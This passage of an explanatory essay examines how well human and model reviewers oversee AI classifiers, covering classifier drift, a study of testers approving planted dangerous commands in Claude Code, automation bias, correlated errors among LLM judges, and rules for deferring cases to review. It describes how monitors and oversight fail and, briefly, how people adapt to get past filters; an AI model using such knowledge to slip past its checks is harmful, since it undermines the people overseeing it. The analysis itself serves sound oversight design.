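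The study didn't measure accuracy, and some of the increase occurred because hospitals had cancelled routine operations, leaving patients who were sicker on average. Still, a jump in the share of flagged cases is a useful warning because an operator can see it without labelling anything. A steady share is less informative. If a new kind of harmful post replaces one that the filter used to catch, the filter may clear it, and the number of flags may hardly change.

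Text classifiers can lose accuracy when the topic or setting changes. The safety classifiers in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) were 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points less accurate on prompts that didn't come from published test sets than on prompts that did, possibly because some had been trained on the published prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B dropped the most, from 91.0% to 33.8%. *Poly-Guard* (2025; unrelated to the multilingual PolyGuard benchmark) compared 19 safety classifiers across eight domains and found that each did well in some and worse in others. A good result in one domain is therefore little reason to trust a classifier in another. LLM Guard, for example, was strongest on social media posts, perhaps because its developers had designed it for informal writing.

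The same is true of languages. LionGuard 2 is weaker on Tamil than on the other languages of Singapore, so its overall catch rate would fall if more users began to write in Tamil, even if the model didn't change. An operator would need to sample cleared Tamil posts separately to notice, because Tamil posts would make up only a small part of a sample of all cleared posts.

Updating the classifier also makes the old measurement obsolete. *Poly-Guard* found that newer models in a series tend to cover more kinds of risk but don't necessarily get better at the common ones. Even without an update, the measurement can go out of date, because people who want to get past a filter learn what it clears and adapt.

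Operators therefore have to keep sampling, but routine samples are slow to reveal a change. Suppose an operator labels 5,000 of the 989,060 cleared items each month. If 50 of the cleared items are misses, the experts will find none in about 78% of months. If misses triple to 150, they will still find none in about 47%. Combining a year's samples gives 60,000 labels and a much better estimate of the average, but a filter that began to fail in October might look acceptable until well into the following year. An operator who knows that something has changed, such as the model, the users or the news, will learn more by drawing a large sample immediately than by waiting for monthly samples to add up.

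## Whether the reviewer does better than the filter

An operator can estimate how often the filter is wrong by sampling the cases it cleared. This doesn't show whether a reviewer would be wrong less often, though people who argue for review usually assume so. A reviewer can correct the filter's errors but can also overturn correct answers.

### Errors corrected and answers spoiled

Let $e$ be the share of cases the filter gets wrong, $c$ the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and $s$ the share of the filter's right answers that the reviewer spoils. If the reviewer sees every case, the share of right answers changes by

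$$G = e\,c - (1-e)\,s$$

Review reduces errors only if $G$ is positive, that is, if $e$ is larger than $s/(c+s)$. Suppose the filter is wrong on 2% of cases, and the reviewer corrects half of its errors but spoils 2% of its right answers. The reviewer then corrects 1% of all cases and spoils 1.96%, so the operator would get fewer errors without the reviewer.

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, give enough detail to work out both rates. They used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. A radiologist or a commercial AI system marked anything suspicious, and a second radiologist, who could see the marks, accepted them, dismissed them or added more. Across 1,760 readings of single breasts, the first reader was wrong 446 times. The second reader corrected 213 of those errors (48%) and spoiled 68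 of the 1,314 right answers (5.2%), which raised accuracy from about 75% to 83%. (The accuracies that the paper gives for the first readers imply fewer errors than its table does, so these shares are approximate.)

With those two rates, the second reader helps only if the first reader is wrong more than about 10% of the time. If the first reader had been wrong only 5% of the time, the same second reader would have done harm, unless they had also become more reluctant to overrule the first.

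If the first reader had served as a filter, the same second readers would have seen only the images the first reader flagged. They would have dismissed 193 of the 394 false alarms, but also 13 of the 316 correctly flagged cancers. The first reader missed 52 other cancers, and the second readers would not have seen the images in which they found 20 of them. The formula, like accuracy, counts a dismissed cancer and an unnecessary recall equally.

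### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command each

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) provides the most direct comparison between people and a fast classifier. Anthropic wanted to know whether letting auto mode's classifier approve or block Claude Code's actions was at least as safe as asking the user each time.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous ran if they did.) The classifier judged the same commands:

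| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier caught 89%. The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%, so putting a tester behind the classifier would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. They stopped nearly 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, so they did worse on the ones it missed, perhaps because those looked less alarming.

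The testers also did worse later in a session. Even early on, they refused only about 17% of dangerous commands, and after 50 or more prompts they refused about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have included more of the fast clickers.

The comparison covers only dangerous commands. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless ones in this study, and a tester who refused everything would have had a perfect score. In the company's earlier test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of real actions, so it probably didn't reach 89% by blocking indiscriminately, but that test used different commands.

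There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where they would have lost nothing if a database were deleted. The planted commands were also obviously dangerous, which suits a classifier that judges an action from the written record. Its earlier misses showed that it is weaker at judging what the user has agreed to. A developer working on their own project knows what they agreed to, but a hired tester knows much less about this. The 5% may therefore understate what a real user would add, though it would be surprising if this closed most of the gap of 75 percentage points.

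Users seem to review more carefully when they're asked about the work itself. They approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. The 97% alone is weak evidence of how carefully they check commands, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval. It matters more that 62% of users have at some point either turned the prompts off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, so for many people the real alternative to the classifier was no review at all.

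Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This is much weaker evidence than the experiment, because the percentages describe only flagged sessions. If each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the monitoring flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 automatic ones, there would be 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful automatic ones, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Users also choose their own mode, and a cautious developer may well switch to manual approval for work that could damage a live system.

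Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. A catch rate of 13.6% casts some doubt on that advice. It is easier to defend when the user reviews a few commands on a system they know and care about, but the study didn't test anyone in that position.

### Rare targets and repeated prompts

One likely cause of these misses is that targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one in 100 did.

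*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. People's ability to tell targets from everything else hardly changed, but their own threshold, the amount of evidence they wanted before reporting a target, rose by about 1.8 standard deviations. Professional searchers, such as radiologists and baggage screeners, showed no reliable advantage over novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true effect is probably somewhat smaller than the average.

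A first filter helps reviewers by making harmful items less rare among those they see. In the example with a million items, one item in 1,000 is harmful, compared with about one in 11 flagged items. A developer who has to approve every command doesn't get this help, because no filter has first removed most of the harmless ones.

The effect is hard to remove by other means. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, based on 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50%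 of trials. If that is right, shorter shifts may help a reviewer more than better instructions would.

Repetition may matter as well as rarity. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects on GitHub. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest tenth. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

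Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality. The agents received updates during the study, so their code may have improved, and reviewers should approve more and comment less when the code is better. The falling catch rate in Anthropic's experiment is better evidence of declining attention, because the right answer there was always to refuse.

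Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to make developers review actions more carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. However, the respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and heavy users may simply hear about more incidents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since it may come from fatigue or the need to keep working.

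Sometimes the prompt gives the reviewer too little information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traced problems in 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt may ask permission to run a setup script without showing what the script will do, so even a careful user can't tell whether it is safe.

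### Deferring to the machine's answer

A reviewer who sees the classifier's answer before judging the case may simply adopt it, a tendency known as automation bias. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists' accuracy depended heavily on whether the suggestion was right:

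| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how they work with a real product.

A follow-up published in July 2026 used a commercial system. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten radiologists read the same cases twice, first unaided and then, six weeks later, with the AI's marks. On cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at those images slightly less closely.

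When the AI wrongly flagged something harmless, the readers still did better with its help, correctly clearing 39% of those cases compared with 21% alone. The study had only 60 cases and ten readers, so the exact figures could easily shift in a larger one. But if the pattern holds, wrongly clearing a case harms a reviewer's judgment more than a false alarm does, and showing reviewers the classifier's verdict on cleared cases could make them overlook the misses they are supposed to find.

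Experience protects some readers, though the studies disagree about how much. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings cut the share of readings that inexperienced readers rated normal from 19 in 30 to 7 in 30, while very experienced readers stayed at 19 in 30. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of invented cases. Wrong risk estimates were associated with a fall in early-stage trainees' share of correct management decisions from 77.3% to 45.3%, while advanced trainees' share barely changed (90.7% and 89.3%). In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, however, even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

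Readers can also be more sceptical of a machine than of a colleague. After adjusting for whether the first reader was right, Sossavi and colleagues found that second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct decision when the first reader was the AI. They also corrected errors in 19.1% of cases when they knew who the first reader was, compared with 13.6% when they didn't. The AI in that study raised many false alarms, and the second readers knew its expected performance, which probably made it easier for them to be sceptical.

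### Who is right when they disagree

In a yes-or-no decision, a reviewer changes the outcome only by disagreeing with the filter, and when they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Review therefore reduces errors only if the reviewer is right in more than half of the disagreements.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than people alone where people beat the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI beat people.

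More recent results vary just as widely. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* counted who was right when radiologists in Singapore disagreed with an AI system. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* did the same for X-rays of children with brittle bones, counting only disagreements in which at least five radiologists opposed the AI. The table sets these beside the disagreements in the two studies described earlier:

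| Reviewers | Disagreements | Reviewer right |
|---|---|---|
| Testers approving dangerous commands | 806 | 6 (0.7%) |
| Junior residents reading mammograms, Singapore | 838 | 278 (33%) |
| Senior residents, Singapore | 380 | 142 (37%) |
| Consultants, Singapore | 319 | 145 (45%) |
| Second readers of mammograms, first reader human or AI | 281 | 213 (76%) |
| Five or more radiologists opposing the AI on fractures | 86 | 76 (88%) |

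The first row makes the reviewers look worse than the other rows do, because it leaves out any harmless commands that the classifier would have blocked and a tester would rightly have approved. The last row overstates their performance, since five radiologists who agree are better than one. Even so, whether review reduces or increases errors clearly depends on which reviewer is paired with which filter. The Singapore consultants would have increased the number of errors if they had overruled the AI every time they disagreed with it.

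The consultants could still have helped under a rule that recalls a woman if either the consultant or the AI sees something suspicious. In 157 of their 319 disagreements, the AI had found a cancer that the consultant missed, and in 66 the consultant had found one that the AI missed. The rule would catch the cancers in both groups, but it would also include the false alarms that each raises alone.

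### Green's case against relying on human oversight

If review helps in some settings and harms in others, a rule that only requires a human reviewer could protect nobody. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms and argued that they share two flaws. People mostly can't do the oversight required of them, and requiring it as if they could makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable. The agency can then keep using the algorithm, while the junior official who was supposed to catch its mistakes is blamed for them.

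Green wants a government agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification, which would need approval before the agency could use the algorithm. Green doesn't conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone.

One reply to Green is that most oversight fails because organisations set it up badly. Spatola (2026) argues this in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, though he does not discuss Green. He argues that agencies should check whether reviewers have enough time for real scrutiny, test whether they can still spot failures after long exposure to the system, and make sure they can overrule it in practice. He also reports from his own research that people who get used to direct answers from an AI become worse at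 noticing even obvious errors.

The evidence for these remedies is uneven. More time alone may not help much, since forcing slower answers didn't help with rare targets. Cutting the number of decisions looks more promising, given how few dangerous commands the testers caught after 50 prompts. Better information has somewhat stronger support, because second readers corrected more errors when they knew which first reader they were checking. Authority can't improve a reviewer's judgment, but it is clearly necessary, since police in Baltimore County responded to a gun alert even though three reviewers had cancelled it.

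Green's first claim therefore seems too strong as a general rule, because radiologists who corrected 48% of the first reader's errors were doing real oversight. This objection doesn't affect his demand for evidence, and Spatola's proposals for testing reviewers are similar to that demand. An organisation that says its reviewers catch the classifier's errors can test this by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

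### A larger model as the reviewer

A larger model doesn't tire after 50 prompts, and it can review more cases than any team of people could. But it may have learned to make the same mistakes as the model it checks.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Replacing both the filter and the reviewer with better models could therefore make their remaining mistakes more alike. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

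In a yes-or-no decision there is only one wrong answer, so what matters is whether the models fail on the same cases. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. For $k$ judges with average correlation $\bar\phi$, the number of independent judges who would provide as much information is

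$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. A majority vote scored about the same as the best single model on one dataset (72.0% against 71.8%) and worse on another (77.7% against 84.2%).

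*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) got a similar result with ten other judges, whose votes together were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed didn't remove the shared errors. On the Colombian law questions, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered 98.4% of them correctly.

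The effect on a second opinion can be large. If two models each have an error rate $p$ and their errors have correlation $\phi$, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is

$$p + \phi(1-p)$$

In the million-item example, a second model with the same false-alarm rate would repeat about 100 of the 9,990 false alarms if its errors were unrelated to the first model's. If the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.39, it would repeat nearly 4,000. This is only an illustration, because Kohli's judges were wrong about a third of the time on a different task, and rarer errors might overlap more or less. Still, it shows why a reviewing model's error rate on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to its performance on cases another model has already got wrong.

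These studies compared language models with one another. A probe or a small encoder may fail on different cases than a large model does, as Anthropic's probe seemed to. A person's errors may differ even more, but perhaps only if they judge the case before seeing the machine's answer. In the fracture study, agreement between radiologists on each examination rose from 0.52 to 0.74 (where 1 is complete agreement) when they had the AI's help. Some of that increase may come from more accurate readings, but reviewers who all rely on the same AI are more likely to repeat its mistakes.

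Shared errors also distort estimates of a filter's catch rate. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models and found that this overrated models less accurate than the grader, because a wrong answer was marked right whenever the grader had given the same one. An operator who asks a large model to label a sample of cleared cases is likely to have the same problem. The large model will miss some of the same cases the filter missed, so the filter's catch rate will look higher than it is.

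## Which cases to hand on for review

A reviewer who misses some errors and changes some right answers to wrong ones can still be worth consulting on some cases. Whether to hand on a case depends on how likely the filter is to be wrong about it, how much harm each kind of error does, how good the reviewer is, and how much time and money the review takes.

### The error rate at which review pays

The filter's answer on a given case has some chance $p$ of being wrong, and an uncorrected error causes a loss $L$. Without a review, the expected loss is therefore $pL$.

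A review costs $c$, which covers the reviewer's time and any harm from the delay. The reviewer corrects a share $q$ of the filter's errors, so $p(1-q)L$ of the original loss remains. The reviewer also spoils a share $f$ of the filter's right answers, with a loss of $H$ each time, which adds $(1-p)fH$. Review pays when

$$pL > c + p(1-q)L + (1-p)fH$$

Solving for $p$ gives the break-even error rate:

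$$p > \frac{c + fH}{qL + fH}$$

If $qL$ is smaller than $c$, review is never worthwhile, even when the filter is certain to be wrong. If $c$ is zero and both kinds of error are equally harmful, the limit is $f/(q+f)$, as it was for the second readers of mammograms.

An older, simpler rule for handing on cases is also the best known. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best way to decide which cases a recognition system should refuse to answer. Chow's rule gives each refusal a fixed penalty, whatever happens to the case afterwards. In our terms, the reviewer corrects every error and spoils no correct answers, so $q = 1$, $f = 0$, and the limit is $c/L$.

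Suppose a review costs 2, an uncorrected error costs 1,000, and the reviewer never spoils a right answer. Under Chow's rule, any case with more than a 0.2% chance of error would go to review. If the reviewer corrects 80% of errors, the limit rises to 2/800, or 0.25%. If the reviewer corrects only 5%, roughly the rate Anthropic's testers achieved on the dangerous commands its classifier had allowed, the limit is 2/50, or 4%. An operator who assumes the reviewer corrects 80% of errors when the true rate is 5% will lose money, on average, by reviewing cases between the last two limits.

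Reviewers can also make right answers wrong, which raises both limits. If each reviewer does this to 1% of right answers, at a loss of 50 per answer, the limits become 0.31% and 5%.

The formula also shows why nobody reviews everything a good filter clears. In the million-item example, about one cleared item in 19,800 was harmful. Sending all cleared items to the better reviewer would prevent an average loss of 0.04 per item but cost 2 per item. This would be worthwhile only if a miss cost about 50,000. Reviewing cleared items therefore makes sense only if there is a way to pick out those much more likely than average to have been wrongly cleared.

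### Separate limits for clearing and flagging

For yes-or-no decisions, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) expresses Chow's rule as a range of probabilities. If an error carries a penalty of 1 and handing on a case carries a penalty of $c$, the system hands on every case whose probability of being positive is between $c$ and $1-c$. When $c$ is 0.2, the system decides cases below 20% or above 80% itself. The range is symmetrical because misses and false alarms carry the same penalty.

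They rarely are. Let $s$ be the chance that a case is harmful, $M$ the loss from a miss and $A$ the loss from a false alarm. Suppose the reviewer catches a share $r$ of the harmful cases they see and wrongly flags a share $g$ of the harmless ones, whatever the filter said. If the filter would clear the case, its answer is wrong with probability $s$, and review pays when

$$s > \frac{c + gA}{rM + gA}$$

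If the filter would flag the case, it is wrong with probability $1-s$. The two losses change places, because the reviewer can now prevent a false alarm but may release something harmful:

$$1 - s > \frac{c + (1-r)M}{(1-g)A + (1-r)M}$$

With a review cost of 2, a loss of 1,000 from a miss, and a reviewer who catches 80% of harmful cases and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, the limits are:

| Loss from a false alarm | Clear without review if the chance of harm is below | Flag without review if it is above |
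|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.3% | 8% |
| 200 | 0.7% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 2.7% | 83% |

In the first row, the filter acts alone on any case with more than an 8% chance of being harmful, even if the case is probably harmless. A false alarm does little harm there, and this reviewer would release a fifth of the harmful cases. Above 8%, those releases would do more harm than the reviewer would prevent by correcting false alarms. When a false alarm does ten times as much harm, for example because a flag closes somebody's account, the threshold rises to about 49%.

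Errors in the estimated probabilities are another reason to set two thresholds. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best one when these errors are present, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) presents a method for operators who can't quantify the losses, which instead limits the share of cases handed on from each class.

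### Whether confidence can supply the error rate

We need $p$ for each case to use the formula, and the obvious source is the classifier's confidence. If the classifier is 97% confident, we can set $p$ at 3%, provided the classifier is calibrated, meaning that 97% of the answers it gives at 97% confidence are right.

To check calibration, an operator groups labelled cases by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. This is easy when stated confidence is around 80% but hard at the extremes, where the break-even limit often lies. By the rule of three, showing that a group's error rate is below 0.25% takes about 1,200 labelled cases with no errors.

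To choose which cases to review, an operator needs a classifier that tends to give wrong answers lower confidence than right ones. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. For example, a classifier that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but an operator can't use its confidence to decide which tenth of its answers to check. Operators can use labelled cases to correct confidence scores that are too high or too low, but this won't help them choose cases if the scores don't already tend to be lower for wrong answers.

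A classifier that tends to be less confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones lets the operator trade coverage, the share of cases the classifier decides itself, for accuracy. Raising the confidence threshold reduces coverage, and the remaining answers should be more accurate. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), restating Chow's result, notes that the first cases handed on bring the largest gain in accuracy. The gain from each further case shrinks as the operator hands on more.

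### Jev and Laya at 80% confidence

*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested this trade-off on Jev and Laya, Jev's main open-source alternative. Both accept written instructions and return a choice from a fixed list and a confidence value. In the results below, the models also received similar posts that moderators or annotators had already labelled. The last two columns cover only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8.

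| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy on all cases | Coverage | Accuracy on cases decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModerationBench (safe or unsafe) | Jev | 86.7% | 71.9% | 94.3% |
| ModerationBench | Laya | 66.0% | 19.2% | 63.4% |
| OLID (offensive or not) | Jev | 73.5% | 54.6% | 85.5% |
| HateXplain (offensive or normal) | Jev | 66.1% | 48.3% | 74.9% |
| PluRule, six large Reddit communities (which rule, if any) | Jev | 65.1% | 45.0% | 79.5% |
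| HateModerate (which of 41 Facebook policies, if any) | Jev | 51.0% | 35.5% | 75.8% |
| HateModerate | Laya | 22.0% | 5.2% | 27.9% |

On ModerationBench, Jev's confidence is useful for choosing which posts to hand on. Of 3,689 posts from the social network Bluesky, Jev would decide about 2,650 and get 150 wrong. Reviewers would get the other 1,040 or so, about a third of which Jev got wrong. Handing on 28% of the posts would therefore give reviewers a chance to correct 69% of the errors.

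Whether 94.3% accuracy is enough depends on the losses from errors and from reviews. If a review carries a loss of 2 and corrects 80% of errors, leaving these confident answers unreviewed makes sense only if the average loss from an error is less than about 44. On HateModerate, where nearly a quarter of the confident answers were wrong, the threshold is about 10.

The two benchmarks aren't directly comparable. On HateModerate, Jev had to name the right policy, so recognising a violation but naming another policy counted as an error. In the same setting, it was right 83.3% of the time about whether a post broke any policy. A platform that only needs to know whether to remove a post would find far fewer errors in these answers than one that has to tell the user which rule they broke.

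Laya's confidence is a poor guide to which cases need review. On ModerationBench, its confident answers were less accurate than its answers overall, and both were less accurate than calling every post safe, which would have been right 70% of the time. In one of the PluRule tests, Laya's average confidence was 22.1% when it was right and 22.2% when it was wrong.

Laya's results also show that a calibration measure can make a model look better than it is. The Brier score is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. On HateModerate, Laya scored 0.214 and Jev 0.223. Laya was usually wrong but seldom reported high confidence, which kept the gap small. However, its confidence separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance.

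Even Jev's 0.8 corresponds to different levels of accuracy on different datasets. Its confident answers were more than 80% accurate on OLID and ModerationBench, but not on the other datasets. An operator would also need to know how many of the confident errors were misses and how many were false alarms, which Mazzoni and Failla's accuracy figures don't show. About 30% of the ModerationBench posts were unsafe, a far higher share than on most platforms, so the mix of errors on live traffic would probably differ.

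### Predicting when a language model is wrong

If a model's own confidence is unreliable, a second model can learn to predict its errors. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine language models, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama. Each model judged content by choosing one of four answers: yes, no, there isn't enough evidence, or the definition doesn't settle the case. A simple linear model then estimated the chance that the answer was right. It used the probabilities behind the answer, the confidence the model reported in words or numbers, and whether the model had called the case inconclusive.

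The separate options for missing evidence and unclear definitions help show who should handle a case. A senior moderator may be able to settle a case with unclear evidence, but if the policy doesn't cover it, someone has to change the policy.

Bachar and colleagues used 1,680 English texts and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. They tested the predictor on about 900 text judgments, 150 of them wrong, and about 300 video judgments, 45 of them wrong. For GPT-4o mini on text, the best simple confidence measure ranked a right answer above a wrong one 83.6% of the time, and the predictor did so 93.5% of the time. For GPT-4o, the two figures were almost the same, at 90.5% and 90.6%. On the videos, the predictor did better than the simple measures for GPT-4o mini but worse for some other models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (68.3% against 75.2%).

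They also asked the models to reason in writing first, which inflated confidence and made calibration worse. Chegini and colleagues had found a similar problem with safety classifiers that reason.

The reported savings need more caution. For GPT-4o mini on text, the expected cost is $38 with the predictor, $132 with the best simple measure, and $127 with no review. But the cost formula credits each caught error twice, by leaving out its loss and then also subtracting that loss from the total. The published test of other cost ratios also has a problem. For several models, the total cost falls and then rises as review becomes more expensive, although at a fixed threshold it could only rise.

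Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at 0.64 times the cost of an error and assumed that reviewers catch every error they see. Under the break-even formula, review then lowers the total cost only if more than 64% of the cases handed on are errors. The published scores imply that, for GPT-4o mini, about 71% of the 148 cases the predictor handed on were errors, against 35% of the 331 that the simple measure handed on. The predictor was clearly better at choosing cases, but reviewing them would have lowered the total cost only slightly, and reviewing the simple measure's cases would have raised it. For GPT-4o, about 62% of the cases the predictor handed on were errors, just below the break-even point.

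If the reviewer corrected only 80% of errors, the limit would rise from 64% to 80%, and none of these methods would have been worthwhile.

### When low confidence is a poor reason to hand on

Most systems hand on the cases in which the first stage has the least confidence. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out when that is the right choice. They proved that the best rule compares the two stages on each case $x$, and hands it on when

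$$\Pr(\text{second stage right} \mid x) - \Pr(\text{first stage right} \mid x) > c$$

The difference on the left equals $pq - (1-p)f$, so this is the break-even formula with both losses set to 1. Confidence reflects only the first stage. Ranking by confidence gives the best results if the second stage is equally reliable on every case, because the difference then depends only on the first stage's uncertainty. Jitkrittum and colleagues found that it also works well in many ordinary settings, but they identified three in which it can fail.

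Choosing which cases to hand on by the first model's confidence can work poorly when the second model is a specialist. One experiment paired a small general image classifier with a larger one trained on every dog picture in a standard collection but only 2% or 4% of the other pictures. Ranking by confidence sent the larger model pictures of other things, on which it could do worse than the small model. A rule that took account of the larger model's strengths sent it the dog pictures, and the pair classified more pictures correctly.

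Labels can also be noisy. When the researchers gave random labels to some categories, neither model could do better than chance on them. The first model had low confidence on these cases, so the confidence rule sent them to the larger model unnecessarily. Moderation has similar cases, such as a joke that moderators disagree about.

The third is a change in the data. Both models were trained on many examples of some categories and few of others, then given all categories equally often. The larger model did better on the categories that were rare in training, but the first model's confidence didn't reflect that difference.

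To fix this, Jitkrittum and colleagues train a small model on labelled cases to predict where the second stage is right and the first is wrong. The small model uses only the first stage's output, so it can decide whether to hand a case on before the second stage runs. It helped in all three settings. But when the larger model had trained on 8% of the other pictures, its strengths were harder to predict, and one version of the small model did well on its training data but poorly on new pictures.

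### Learning to defer

The same idea applies to human reviewers. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) called it learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly*. A model that learns to reject, in Chow's sense, hands on a case whenever it is too unsure of its own answer. Learning to defer also takes into account how well the reviewer will do on that case.

Madras and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer model that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment and is uncertain about them. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the model's answer, despite its uncertainty. Similarly, if a reviewer is biased against some group, passing on more of that group's cases would expose more of them to the bias. Madras and colleagues proved that choosing cases by the model's uncertainty alone is equivalent to also considering the reviewer's errors when the reviewer's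 expected loss is the same on every case.

In that approach the classifier can also adapt to the reviewer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train the classifier and the rule for handing on together, by adding "hand on" to the list of possible answers. If $\pi_y$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label and $\pi_{\text{hand on}}$ the probability it gives to handing on, the training loss for one case is

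$$-\log \pi_y - \mathbf{1}[\text{expert right}]\,\log \pi_{\text{hand on}}$$

The second term, which rewards handing a case on, counts only if the expert judged that case correctly. Training pushes the model towards the correct label whether or not the expert was right.

The benefit is clearest for a small model. Mozannar and Sontag describe a classifier that can only draw a straight line between categories and must handle two groups of cases. Trained alone on both groups, it fits neither. If the expert is perfect on the larger group, the best classifier fits its line to the smaller group and hands the larger one to the expert. A probe or other very small filter might gain in the same way, because it can't learn everything either.

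Their proof guarantees the best rule only if training can choose among all possible functions, but a small classifier can represent only some of them. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that this family of training losses lacks a stronger guarantee called realizable consistency. This means training may not find a classifier and rule that make no errors together, even if such a pair exists among those permitted.

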